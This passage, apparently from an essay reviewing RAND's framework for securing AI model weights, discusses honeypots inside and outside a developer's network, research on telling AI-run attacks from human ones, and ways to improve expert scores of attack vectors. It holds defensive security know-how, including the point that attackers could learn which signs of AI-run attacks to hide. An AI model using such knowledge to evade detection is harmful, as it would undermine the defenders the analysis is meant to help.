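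The essay also recommends honeypots, which are decoy systems that invite attack. A honeypot's operator can record every visitor, including those who fail, and so count all the attacks on it. But decoys on the open internet will mostly attract attackers who search widely, and a state that wants one developer's weights has no reason to visit those decoys. Decoys inside the developer's own network could catch such an intruder, and RAND recommends them from level 3 upward, but the developer could keep the results secret.

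Research on how AI-run attacks differ from human ones would help investigators tell the two apart. Attackers could use the same research to learn which signs to hide or fake, so the most reliable methods may be ones that investigators don't publish.

Expert judgement could improve too. If RAND published the range of scores for each vector, readers could distinguish a 3 that everybody agreed on from a 3 that averaged 1s and 5s. Researchers could also ask experts to predict the results of simulated attacks, then give more weight to the experts who predicted well. But no exercise can reproduce 1,000 people working for years with a billion dollars, so simulations would test the experts' judgement of criminals and ordinary state operations better than their judgement of the strongest attackers.
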